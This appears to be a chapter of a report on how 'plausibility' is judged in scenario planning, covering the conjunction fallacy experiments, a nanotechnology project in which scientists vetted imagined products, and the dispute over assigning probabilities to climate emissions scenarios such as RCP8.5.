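A good causal connection can also raise people's estimates of probability when it should not. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although this is only one of the ways in which a suspension could come about. (Both figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers.)

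The forecasters did the same with oil, giving a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller here because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of higher prices. In a similar test, students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a flood with that death toll caused by an earthquake in California.

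Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The most famous example is Linda, an imaginary woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Expert knowledge did little to prevent the mistake. When doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, on average 91% put a common symptom combined with a rare one above the rare one alone. Training in statistics helped when the question made the comparison obvious, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still got the Linda question wrong.

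Critics have argued that "probable" has ordinary meanings besides the mathematical one, so people who choose the feminist bank teller may be answering a different and reasonable question. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out with a bet that did not mention probability. Students picked a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green to the front, so it could appear only if the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. Misunderstanding the word "probable" may explain some answers to the Linda question, but it cannot explain the students' choices in the bet.

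The Istanbul result has another possible explanation, which is more favorable to scenario planners. The two averages are inconsistent, but we can't tell from that which one was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have found the story too convincing and estimated too high. Or those who did not read about it may have overlooked the most likely cause of a break in relations and estimated too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. A scenario can therefore remind people of something they had missed and still lead them to overestimate the probability of that particular story.

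Tversky and Kahneman point out that a conjunction cannot outrank its parts in Dempster and Shafer's theory or in possibility theory either, so planners cannot use these formal theories of plausibility to defend a higher estimate for the longer story. They could defend it only as a judgement of coherence, since adding a cause can make a story more coherent. But Tversky and Kahneman asked for likelihood and found that coherence influenced the answers, so asking for a probability does not stop people from judging how coherent the story is. It does make the mistake detectable, because a group that gives the invasion and the break in relations 0.47% and the break alone 0.14% has contradicted itself. If the group had instead called the first "plausible" and the second "not very plausible", it might only have been describing the quality of the stories.

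Surprise does not follow the rules of probability either. Tversky and Kahneman note that it is more surprising to hear that a tennis champion lost the first set than that she lost the first set and won the match. Yet the second outcome cannot be more probable, because it includes the first. This is a reason not to treat a ranking of finished scenarios by surprise as a ranking by likelihood, though it is no objection to using "surprising" to collect extreme values, as Derbyshire and colleagues recommend.

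Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In this version, 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure. The share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. A workshop could similarly ask for the chance of an outcome by any route before anyone presents a story about one route.

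Stories can also mislead people about plans. Suppose a project has seven stages, each with a 90% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. The project is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, but the story of success is a single series of likely steps, while failure can happen in seven ways, each of them unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will tend to favour the successful scenario. They still consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

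As Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge, the problems in these experiments were designed to bring out errors, so the percentages do not measure how often planners make those errors in ordinary work.

### What scenarios do to confidence

Planners often write several scenarios to avoid becoming too sure of one future. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) tested whether this works by asking business students to forecast things such as profit margins or market share. For each forecast, they gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. Their ranges were wider after they had worked with scenarios. Schoemaker's explanation was that a detailed story makes a neglected outcome feel more likely than it should, and that this bias can offset another, people's tendency to be too sure of their first forecast.

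Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast figures such as the world's population over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make students less confident than reading one.

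*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a comparison group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The results may also differ because the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished people's stated confidence from their uncertainty about the value, and the number and type of scenarios did affect the uncertainty. Someone can give a wider range and also feel surer of having thought the matter through.

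A later experiment, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, had some people base a forecast on one scenario and others do so after also seeing an opposing scenario. It reports that the opposing scenario pushed forecasts further in the direction of the scenario they were based on and made people more confident in them. An optimistic scenario seems to look more optimistic next to a gloomy one. A planner who presents a best case and a worst case to encourage caution may therefore get bolder forecasts from people who concentrate on one of them.

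Phadnis and colleagues studied experts rather than students, in workshops at American transport agencies. Company executives, government planners and others advised on investments such as roads, railway lines and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert studied one scenario with a small group in the morning and heard about all of them in the afternoon. In the workshop at a seaport, 69.5% of judgements changed between the start and the end, but the experts' average confidence hardly changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. Confidence also showed no overall rise or fall in a workshop at a state transport department.

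The experts did change which investments they favoured. They became more favourable to a project if it had proved useful in the scenario they had studied, and less favourable if it had not. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments, which is what most planners hope for. The first effect is a little troubling because the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so an expert's scenario was no more likely to come true than the scenarios other experts studied. Some of the change may have been reasonable, because experts could learn that a port was useful in conditions they had never considered. But an agency that showed its advisers only one scenario could push their recommendations towards the investments that did well in it. No comparison group discussed the same projects without scenarios,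 so it is unclear how much of the overall change came from the scenarios and how much from a day of discussion at the workshops.

In these studies of confidence, the researchers supplied or developed scenarios and examined how they affected people's judgements, but did not measure plausibility in any of its four senses. The results are still relevant to the choice between standards, because planners who leave out probabilities often do so to avoid false confidence, and the evidence that several scenarios reduce confidence is mixed.

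### Which scenarios people take seriously

Most people who use a published scenario had no part in writing it. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, offers a model of why such readers discard some energy scenarios and seriously consider others. In this model, readers must find a scenario plausible before they will use it, but they may not use every scenario they find plausible. Plausibility here is closest to the fourth sense, acceptance by a relevant group, although readers may accept a scenario for their own reasons, such as that it seems likely or fits what they know.

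Schmidt-Scheele's book of the same year, *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, draws hypotheses from cognitive psychology, narrative theory, linguistics and the philosophy of science, and tests some of them in an experiment. It explains how judgements of a scenario's plausibility vary with the method used to produce it. If they do, a planning group should be cautious about comparing a story from one method with a table of figures from another, since readers may be reacting partly to the form.

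Readers may also rely on who published a scenario. Braunreiter et al. (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, studied the Swiss energy industry, where executives can choose from many scenarios by universities, companies and campaign groups. The executives often used only a few, and familiarity with the publisher and its style of reporting strongly influenced which ones. This is understandable, because few executives can check a complex model of an energy system. But it means that a company can accept a scenario without examining whether its contents are likely or even consistent. It also narrows the range of futures that the company considers, which the publishers intended to widen.

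None of these studies asked AI researchers to judge scenarios about AI. Experts in a fast-moving field might do better than the doctors and forecasters because they have more relevant knowledge, or worse because they have little feedback on long-range judgements. Repeating the Istanbul test with AI researchers could show which. One group would estimate the chance that people lose control of a powerful AI system by 2032, and another the chance that this happens after AI has taken over most of the research at a leading company. Two more groups would rate how plausible the same two statements are. If the longer statement got the higher probability, AI experts would be making the same error as the forecasters. If it got a higher plausibility rating but a lower probability, they would be using "plausible" to mean something other than "likely", and readers of their reports would need to know that.

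## A nanotechnology project in which scientists certified plausibility

Readers of a published scenario seldom learn how anyone judged it plausible. NanoFutures, a project of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, is an exception, because Cynthia Selin, who led the centre's work on scenarios, published a candid account of the procedure in 2011. Researchers at the centre wrote short descriptions of future products and asked scientists whether the products were technically plausible. In May 2008 they opened a website where a wider range of people could discuss them.

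A US law of 2003 called for social research to accompany and influence nanotechnology research, so the centre had to get people talking about products that did not exist. Public talk about nanotechnology was full of wild claims. Selin thought people tended to dismiss future applications as impossible, which ended the discussion before it reached any social question. Vetting by scientists was meant to prevent this and make a serious conversation possible, in keeping with anticipatory governance, rather than to predict which products were coming.

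### Products without consequences

The centre called its descriptions "scenes" because, unlike most scenarios, they did not tell a story. Each scene described one product in technical detail, in the style of technical sales literature, and left out politics, economics and ethics. Selin calls the scenes naïve. The writers made them so deliberately, because describing a product's consequences would have meant deciding for readers which ones mattered.

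The team chose products related to human enhancement, a theme of the centre's work that year. It took its ideas from claims in scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and wrote ten scenes about products that might arrive in the short, medium or long term. Six of the scenes appeared on the website.

| Scene | Product |
|---|---|
| Engineered tissues | A system that prints tissue with its own blood vessels, so that doctors can build new organs |
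| Living with a brain chip | An implant that feeds information into the brain while the user rests |
| Automated sewer surveillance | Very fast DNA sequencing of waste water, used to screen large populations |
| Disease detector | A device that tracks a person's proteins for signs of illness before symptoms appear |
| Barless prison | An injected drug that a radio signal activates if a prisoner crosses a boundary |
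| Bionic eyes | An optical implant that adds magnification, infra-red and night vision |

López (2004) had already argued in *Bridging the Gaps* that writers on nanotechnology use storytelling devices from science fiction to connect what is possible today to inflated promises about the future, and that this hinders critical analysis of the ethical and social issues. Rewriting an idea from a novel as a technical brochure could easily have the same effect, unless the vetting caught the ideas that had no technical basis.

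Leaving out the social side is also difficult. *NanoFutures* (2008), a blog post, quotes the brain-chip scene's claim that the implant "dramatically decreases the amount of time needed to assimilate new data each day". This assumes that people need to absorb new data every day and would like to do it faster. Selin concedes that presenting the future as a set of products also brings in a framework of markets and consumption, which may hinder deeper thought about identity or religion. Selin still considers products a reasonable choice because they give people something specific to discuss.

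### What the scientists were asked to do

The centre looked for scientists and engineers at its own university whose expertise matched each scene. Its invitation asked them for "leaps in imagination" as well as realism. They were to look for "glaring technical reasons" why a scene was invalid, and it was hoped that they would suggest other routes to the same product. In the workshops, the centre's staff asked whether the scene was feasible and then put more specific questions:

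- Is the technology possible within current understanding, and is the description complete and accurate?
- Does the scene capture what is interesting about this line of research?
- Is there a more elegant or effective way to achieve a similar function?
- What changes would make the scene more plausible?

Only the first of these gives a scientist much chance to reject a scene. The last two are requests for help in improving it. That makes sense if the aim is to produce good material for discussion, but it means the people testing the scenes also helped to write them.

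The scientists then named the search terms they would use to start a research project on the product. Some were specific, such as "neuron chip", and others were general, such as "bionano". Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched 4,700 publications for the terms and reported the leading papers, authors, institutions and countries. Selin regards the results as another layer of plausibility because they connect an imaginary product to research under way.

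A literature search is weak evidence of plausibility because it measures research activity, and scientists can be very active around a product that will never work. For example, many laboratories may be working on chips that record signals from neurons without any of them being close to putting knowledge into a sleeping person's memory.

Finally, each group drew up a research roadmap. The scientists worked back from the finished product to current research, listed the obstacles, and estimated when someone would overcome each one. In some cases this led them to a more elegant way of making the product, and the centre revised the scene. The estimated dates were forecasts, although Selin considers it impossible to predict technology accurately. People could have checked these dates later more easily than any other part of the exercise, but Selin's article does not give them.

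### Three verdicts

A senior scientist and his laboratory approved the sewer scene at once, saying, "Yes, that is exactly how it would work." Public health agencies have since begun sequencing genetic material from sewage, notably to track coronavirus variants, so the scientist seems to have been right about the basic mechanism. The scene was also one of the easier ones to judge, because it mostly required a faster version of something laboratories could already do.

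The brain chip was harder because nobody knew in enough detail how the brain processes memories, so the scene's single chip became a network of chips. Selin describes this as building the uncertainty into the product by choosing a more robust technical path. The change removed a detail that an expert might have objected to, but anyone who wants to write a fact into someone's memory still has to know how the brain would store it.

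The original scene about an adjustable tattoo failed. In it, a tattooist would inject magnetic ink under the skin, and the wearer could then change the design by moving the ink with small electromagnets. An engineer at the university's Center for Solid State Sciences showed the researcher from the centre equations for particles in magnetic fields of different strengths, and explained that a magnet strong enough to move the particles would pull them out of the tissue instead of sideways into a new pattern. The engineer then worked out an alternative in which a tattooist would inject the ink in the desired design and could later remove the whole tattoo with a magnet. This version passed because known calculations supported it.

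The adjustable tattoo is the best evidence that the vetting could exclude something. The idea may well have sounded reasonable to the people who wrote it, and it took someone who knew the physics to see why it would not work.

The engineer could reject the tattoo because scientists understand magnets very well, but they did not understand memory well enough to show that the brain chip would fail. Experts who screen products for glaring technical objections are therefore hardest on those in well-understood fields. They may reject a modest idea with a known flaw and accept a far more ambitious one whose flaws nobody can find yet. In the terms of Dempster and Shafer's theory, the brain chip had a high plausibility and very little belief.

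The vetting's effect on the other scenes is less clear. Selin writes that it reduced the ten scenes to six, but explains only why the tattoo was dropped. The removable tattoo passed the vetting but is not among the six either, so the centre must have had other reasons for choosing scenes.

### "If one technical hurdle was surpassed"

When scientists first read a scene, they quickly said that nobody was doing such work. According to Selin, the facilitator then asked whether the device would work if a single obstacle were removed. The discussion continued with similar hypothetical questions until the scientists had said which hurdles remained and what research might remove them.

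This is a good way to get information from a cautious expert. "No, because the particles would leave the skin" is a much more useful answer than "that's science fiction". People can also use the list of hurdles to decide which research to watch.

As a test of plausibility, though, the question leaves out how likely anyone is to overcome the hurdles. Suppose the sewer scanner faces one hurdle, with a 90% chance that someone overcomes it within twenty years. The brain chip faces four, each with a 30% chance if the earlier ones have been overcome. If both devices would certainly work once their hurdles were gone, the scanner has a 90% chance of working within twenty years and the chip has less than 1%. Yet a scientist who judges them in a world where the hurdles are already gone can honestly say that both would work, which is a small example of what Nordmann calls plausibility squared.

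The centre also had no stated rule about which obstacles the facilitator could set aside. If someone had asked the engineer whether the adjustable tattoo would work with a new material that held the ink at a constant depth, the engineer might have said yes, and the original scene might have been kept. The vetting seems to have depended on whether an expert treated an obstacle as a fact of nature or as a problem for future research, and experts can disagree about that.

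The centre would reply that it never wanted to know how likely the products were. *Making Futures Public* (Rieder, 2013), a Vienna master's thesis based partly on interviews with researchers at the centre, reports that the director, David Guston, compared anticipation to lifting weights in a gym. People do it to build a general capacity to deal with whatever stresses they meet, not because they expect a beam to fall on their chest one day. On this view, discussing the brain chip can be good practice even if nobody ever builds one.

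I find this persuasive as a defence of discussing unlikely products, but less so as a reason for ignoring likelihood altogether. Athletes have limited time and choose exercises partly by what they expect to face, and a centre that can present only six products has to choose too. The centre's publicity also encouraged people to think about likelihood. The Foresight Institute's *Nanodot readers invited to create/edit nano-scenarios* reproduces the invitation, in which the centre called the scenes fictional but introduced them with the question "what should we really expect from the future of nanotechnology?", so a reader could reasonably take the six scenes as part of the answer.

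### Which scientists took part

The centre struggled to find scientists to do the vetting. It began with a mass mailing to experts at the university, and staff delivered scenes by hand. After several attempts, they invited people to focus groups, which produced one session. They then painstakingly arranged the remaining workshops, mostly with scientists who already knew the centre or had experience of science policy. Selin says that personal contacts "mattered a great deal".

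This probably affected the verdicts. Scientists who thought speculating about brain chips was a waste of time presumably ignored the mailing, and they might have been the harshest judges. Those who came tended to understand and perhaps share the centre's aims. Selin was surprised that participants argued little about what was fact and what was fiction. This is less surprising given who attended and that a facilitator asked them to suppose there were no obstacles. Selin does not report in the article how many scientists took part or how often they disagreed.

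Ira Bennett, who ran many of the sessions, describes one in a laboratory meeting where students competed to show their knowledge and imagination while faculty members kept them realistic. Selin compares it to an oral exam. Members of the laboratory told Bennett that the session had helped the students see where their work might lead, beyond the daily tedium of running experiments on macaques and writing algorithms. The centre had hoped for this benefit, since it wanted social and natural scientists to work together. But an oral exam is a poor setting for finding out whether experts agree, because a student who doubted a professor's quick approval would have had little reason to say so.

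### The public's turn

The centre meant the technical vetting to be only preliminary. It told visitors to its website that scientists had evaluated the scenes for technical plausibility, and that it was now up to them to judge whether the scenes were socially, economically, ethically, environmentally and politically plausible, and whether they were desirable. Visitors could argue in a forum, add social detail to the scenes in a wiki, or contribute their own scenes. Rieder notes that in the first two stages the centre aimed at neutral descriptions and relied on relevant expertise, whereas in this one it encouraged people to reassess what the experts had approved.

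The centre invited social scientists who study science and technology, people working on science policy, non-governmental organisations concerned with nanotechnology, and scientists with federal nanotechnology grants. It also invited enthusiasts, including members of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and other powerful new technologies. From the lay public, it invited the university's alumni and people who had taken part in a national citizens' forum on nanotechnology.

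Selin expected these communities to have different standards of plausibility, but the 2011 article does not report what they decided. It refers readers to *Envisioning nanotechnology* (Selin and Hudson 2010) for the analysis of the website entries. That paper examines how far the exercise led to genuine dialogue and describes the risks and benefits of using such media in social research. Selin's account of how people negotiated plausibility is therefore mostly about how the centre negotiated it with scientists.

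One outsider's response survives, in the blog that quoted the brain-chip scene. The blogger praised the centre for presenting only what the chip did and not its possible misuses, then immediately raised some, asking whether people should turn themselves into cyborgs and whether designers might plant opinions in users' minds. The naïve scenes were supposed to provoke this kind of reaction. The vetting was meant to get people past the question of whether anyone knew how to put information into a sleeping brain. It may have worked too well here, since the blogger did not ask that question.

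An earlier post on the same blog, also called *NanoFutures* (2008), said that nanotechnology researchers had evaluated the scenes for plausibility "both in technical terms and in social terms", but they had evaluated only the technical side. One blogger's mistake does not show how most readers understood the project, but it is easy to make when "plausibility" covers both judgements. The mistake matters more because science teachers, museum staff, defence analysts and an environmental group soon asked to use the scenes in their own work, where audiences would know even less about what the scientists had been asked.

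### Selin's defence and von Schomberg's criticism

Selin compares the vetting with the usual practice, in which one technically trained person makes "an utterly ungrounded prediction" of what more funding for their field will do for society. Selin admitted in an earlier draft that the process might seem scientifically deficient, and still acknowledges some limitations in the published article. But scientists in the workshops had to defend their views in front of colleagues, and the literature search and the roadmap provided further checks. Selin calls this triangulation and considers it important where nobody can validate a claim directly.

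The comparison is fair and favours the centre, because a lone promoter of adjustable tattoos would not have met the engineer with the equations. The claim of triangulation is weaker. Surveyors triangulate from separate points, whereas here the same groups of scientists gave the verdict, chose the search terms and drew the roadmap. Showing each scene to two groups that had not spoken to each other would have been a better check. The centre could also have asked how likely someone was to overcome each hurdle by the date on the roadmap. It might reasonably have feared that visitors to the website would ignore a product with a 1% chance, but it could have collected the figures and published them after the discussion.

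René von Schomberg, who worked in the European Commission's research directorate, welcomed NanoFutures as a considerable step forward in *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy* (2011) and asked for a couple more projects like it. But he thought the centre should have started by identifying disputes about the field's basic methods and assumptions, before anyone tried to establish what was plausible. Scientists often have such disputes, and each side may have a plausible approach. Molecular biologists and ecologists disagreed in this way about the risks of genetically modified organisms. In nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing was possible at all.

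This is a fundamental criticism of vetting. A group that shared Drexler's assumptions and one that shared Smalley's could follow the same procedure and reach opposite verdicts on the same scene. Someone who saw only one verdict would not know there was a dispute.

Von Schomberg also argued that every product is an answer to some problem, and that a naïve scene leaves the problem unexamined. The disease detector probably rests on the assumption that doctors ought to find every disease, even if they cannot treat it or the person does not feel ill. Someone who accepts that assumption may overlook prevention through changes in how people live. Von Schomberg would have begun by asking which social problems each technical path is supposed to solve, and who benefits from seeing the problems that way. Selin could answer that the website let visitors raise these questions. Visitors may well have done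 so, but people shown a disease detector and asked for comments are more likely to discuss the detector than what else a health service might have spent the money on.

To improve the evidence, von Schomberg proposed adding a "knowledge assessment" in which scientists and policymakers would together examine the quality of the available knowledge and its gaps. For the brain chip, the participants could have recorded that nobody knew how to write a memory, instead of working around it with a redesign. Von Schomberg doubted that discussion among stakeholders could achieve this, because they tend to repeat the scientists' disagreements and can choose the experts who suit them. They also do not necessarily speak for people who are absent.

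Selin acknowledges that the NanoFutures website excluded anyone without internet access, and that neither the alumni nor the forum participants represented the general public. The forum had 74 members at six sites (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008, *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*), and experts had vetted its background material too.

The centre's criteria for inviting groups did not include whether their members would have to live with a particular product. The clearest example is the barless prison, for which prisoners were not invited, although Rieder describes the drug's possible effects as ranging from mild nausea through temporary incapacitation to death. Invited participants could condemn the idea in the forum or rewrite it in the wiki. The centre had withdrawn the adjustable tattoo when an engineer objected, but Selin describes no step at which participants' objections would have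 led it to withdraw the prison scene.

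## Emissions scenarios since 2000: the record of withholding probabilities

Far more people have relied on climate scenarios than saw the NanoFutures website, and the writers of these scenarios have mostly declined to say how likely each one is. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. It offered 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions, which modellers had produced with six computer models and a wide range of assumptions. The report argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them and that the full range was the best expression of the uncertainty, according to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004).

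### The exchange in Nature

The IPCC ran these scenarios through a climate model and projected that the world would warm by 1.4°C to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100 if governments adopted no climate policies. An engineer planning a sea wall could not tell from this range how likely 5.8°C was.

In May 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to the withholding of probabilities. He argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. He also argued that if experts gave no probabilities, readers would supply their own, with less knowledge. Schneider later added that it is useless to tell policymakers that a meteorite could destroy the Earth without telling them how likely that is, an example that Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) repeat in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally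 likely*.

Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the work on the special report. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, and nobody can repeat a century of population growth, invention and politics. That is a sound objection to deriving probabilities from frequencies, but Schneider was asking for subjective probabilities. The IPCC (2007) summarised both positions and called the matter one of "considerable debate".

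Schneider's prediction about readers came true later in July 2001. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Wigley and Raper quoted the special report's statement that there was "no single most likely" scenario. Since the report gave no likelihoods, they assumed that the 35 scenarios they used were equally likely. They combined these with estimates of four physical uncertainties, such as how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and ran 109,375 simulations. They found a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C, and a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C.

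The engineer could use those figures, but they depend on weighting every scenario equally, which nobody had defended. If the IPCC's modellers had written ten more coal-heavy scenarios, the calculated chance of extreme warming would have risen without any new evidence about coal. Wigley and Raper said the assumption needed further study. They also suspected that some of the highest scenarios were too high, but the equal weights did not reflect this. They reasoned that those scenarios implied so much ozone pollution that governments would probably act against it.

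Lempert and colleagues, who included Nakicenovic and Daniel Sarewitz, made a better case for doing without agreed probabilities. They accepted that researchers can estimate probabilities for physical quantities from data, but thought it imprudent to do so for emissions, because the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. They also expected decision-makers to believe whichever experts' probabilities suited their own values. They proposed instead robust decision making, in which analysts consider likelihood only where it affects the choice. In one analysis they describe, the best near-term policy on emissions depended on just two probabilities, those of severe climate damage and of high climate variability.

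This is a good method for an analyst who has a policy to test, a model and plenty of time, but most readers of the special report had only the scenarios.

### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

In 2011 modellers published four new pathways for use in climate models. They named each one after the extra energy it would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, was also the only one without climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for showing what would happen if governments did nothing.

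Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reports that a sizeable share of recent climate-impact studies had focused on RCP8.5, and that people frequently called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of inaction. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) points out that its designers had meant it as a high-emissions scenario. RCP8.5 was near the top of the range of emissions paths possible without climate policy. Several researchers had begun to criticise its assumption that coal use would expand dramatically.

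In *How to Understand the New IPCC Report*, Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist and long-standing critic of these scenarios, reports that RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, accounted for over 40% of all scenario mentions in one IPCC report of more than 3,000 pages. Although the scenarios were published without likelihoods, they did not get equal attention. The count does not show how many scientists misread them, because it would include passages that call a scenario unlikely.

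In *Emissions*, published in January 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would make for better policy. Some replies were about politics. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of the argument, in which Hausfather expected about 3°C of warming instead of 3–5°C. That is a reason to explain the lower estimate carefully, but it isn't evidence about coal. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think this would change much of substance. Other critics warned that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and force costly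 adjustments if things turned out differently.

RCP8.5 has uses even if it is unlikely. Its strong warming makes the effects of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model. Planners can use it to find the point at which a dam or drainage system would fail. Ho and colleagues add that flood defences typically have to withstand all but very rare floods, such as those with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The height they need can therefore depend on the most extreme projections of sea level, which in turn depend on the most extreme projections of emissions.

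This is a reason to keep a very high pathway in the set, but it doesn't justify omitting the pathway's probability, which the flood planner needs more than most readers do.

### What experts said when asked for numbers

Ho and colleagues asked people who built or used such scenarios how likely various levels of emissions were, assuming that climate policies would be mild at best. They recruited at three meetings in 2016 and 2017 and analysed the answers of 66 experts. Each expert compared every pair of six ranges for the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, moving a slider to show how much more likely one range was than the other. The researchers used these 15 comparisons to calculate a probability distribution for each expert.

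The typical expert's median was about 58 billion tonnes a year, meaning that the expert thought emissions were equally likely to be above or below that level. The experts differed widely, but most of them clearly did not regard the ranges as equally likely, whereas Wigley and Raper had assumed that their scenarios were. Only three of the 66 experts (5%) had a median between 104 and 115 billion tonnes, the range of the scenario family that includes SSP5-8.5, and none had a higher one.

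That 5% is the share of experts who thought emissions were about as likely as not to be that high, not the probability the experts gave to such emissions. The others could still think them possible. The middle half of a typical expert's distribution spanned about 52 billion tonnes. If the distribution were bell-shaped around 58 billion, the expert would be giving emissions above 104 billion roughly a 12% chance, which is too high for a flood planner to ignore even though such emissions are far from the expert's best guess.

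Another limit of the survey is that some of the people invited objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios and refused to take part, so the results leave out committed opponents. Participants were mostly confident in their own answers but expected other experts to disagree. Six computer models in a separate study gave higher figures, with a typical median of 87 billion tonnes. Ho and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been influenced by groupthink, or that the models gave too wide a range because they treated population and economic growth as unrelated.

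People who use climate scenarios still want probabilities for them. In May 2025, a French business school's climate institute published the paper *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* by Rebonato, Melin and Zhang.

### Choosing a new highest pathway

The next IPCC assessment will draw on new scenarios from ScenarioMIP. This group chooses scenarios for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate centres around the world run the same experiments on their models. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the scenario design for CMIP's seventh phase in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Detlef van Vuuren, the lead author, had also worked on Ho's survey.

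The design requires the highest of the seven scenarios to have emissions "as high as plausible". The paper defines a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood". In a box on terminology, Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that they set no numerical threshold. They call a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for the exercise, which they describe as a subjective judgement. One possible test is whether a chain of causes that fits current science could lead to the outcome.

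This is mainly the first of the four senses of "plausible", at least modestly likely, and partly the second, consistent with present knowledge. Van Vuuren and colleagues do not publish probabilities because these would need choices of method and subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. But the field would also need a shared judgement to agree on where "non-negligible" begins. Van Vuuren and colleagues also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, which is already a rough ranking by likelihood.

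By this standard, they find that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions trends. These reasons are evidence that the pathway is unlikely, but they don't make it physically impossible or incoherent as a story.

The new High scenario assumes that governments roll back climate policies and stop cooperating, that interest in fossil fuels grows, and that low-emission technology fails to develop. The designers checked whether there would be enough fuel. The scenario burns considerably more than the known reserves that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, but less than the estimated total, so there would be enough if prices or technology changed. They also assumed that climate change does no damage to the economy, because other researchers will use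 the scenarios to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. According to the paper, the scenarios' plausibility depends on this assumption, which matters most for the highest ones. This is a clear case of what Nordmann calls plausibility squared, since warming of more than 3°C would probably harm economic growth.

Modellers tried versions of the High scenario based on rapid economic growth and on rivalry between nations. The growth version often had slightly higher emissions, but the designers preferred rivalry because countries in that world would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more interesting to people who study climate impacts. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns the scenario's usefulness rather than how high emissions could plausibly go.

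According to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026), the central estimate of warming by 2100 under the highest scenario has fallen from 4.6°C to 3.3°C, the first such fall in four generations of scenarios. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the modellers' own explainer, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C on the new pathway because the physics is uncertain. A planner can therefore still justify testing a dam against 4°C.

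RealClimate (2026), a blog run by climate scientists, treated the change as routine because modellers have to keep many inputs up to date. That is partly right, but the update also involved deciding which futures no longer deserve attention, and researchers make that decision differently. The paper on the new design names only SSP5-8.5 as implausible at the high end. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast program for imitating climate models, also calls the next-highest older scenario, SSP3-7.0, "rather implausible" unless governments reverse their policies. Without a stated threshold, a reader can't tell whether the two papers disagree about the evidence or only about what "implausible" means.

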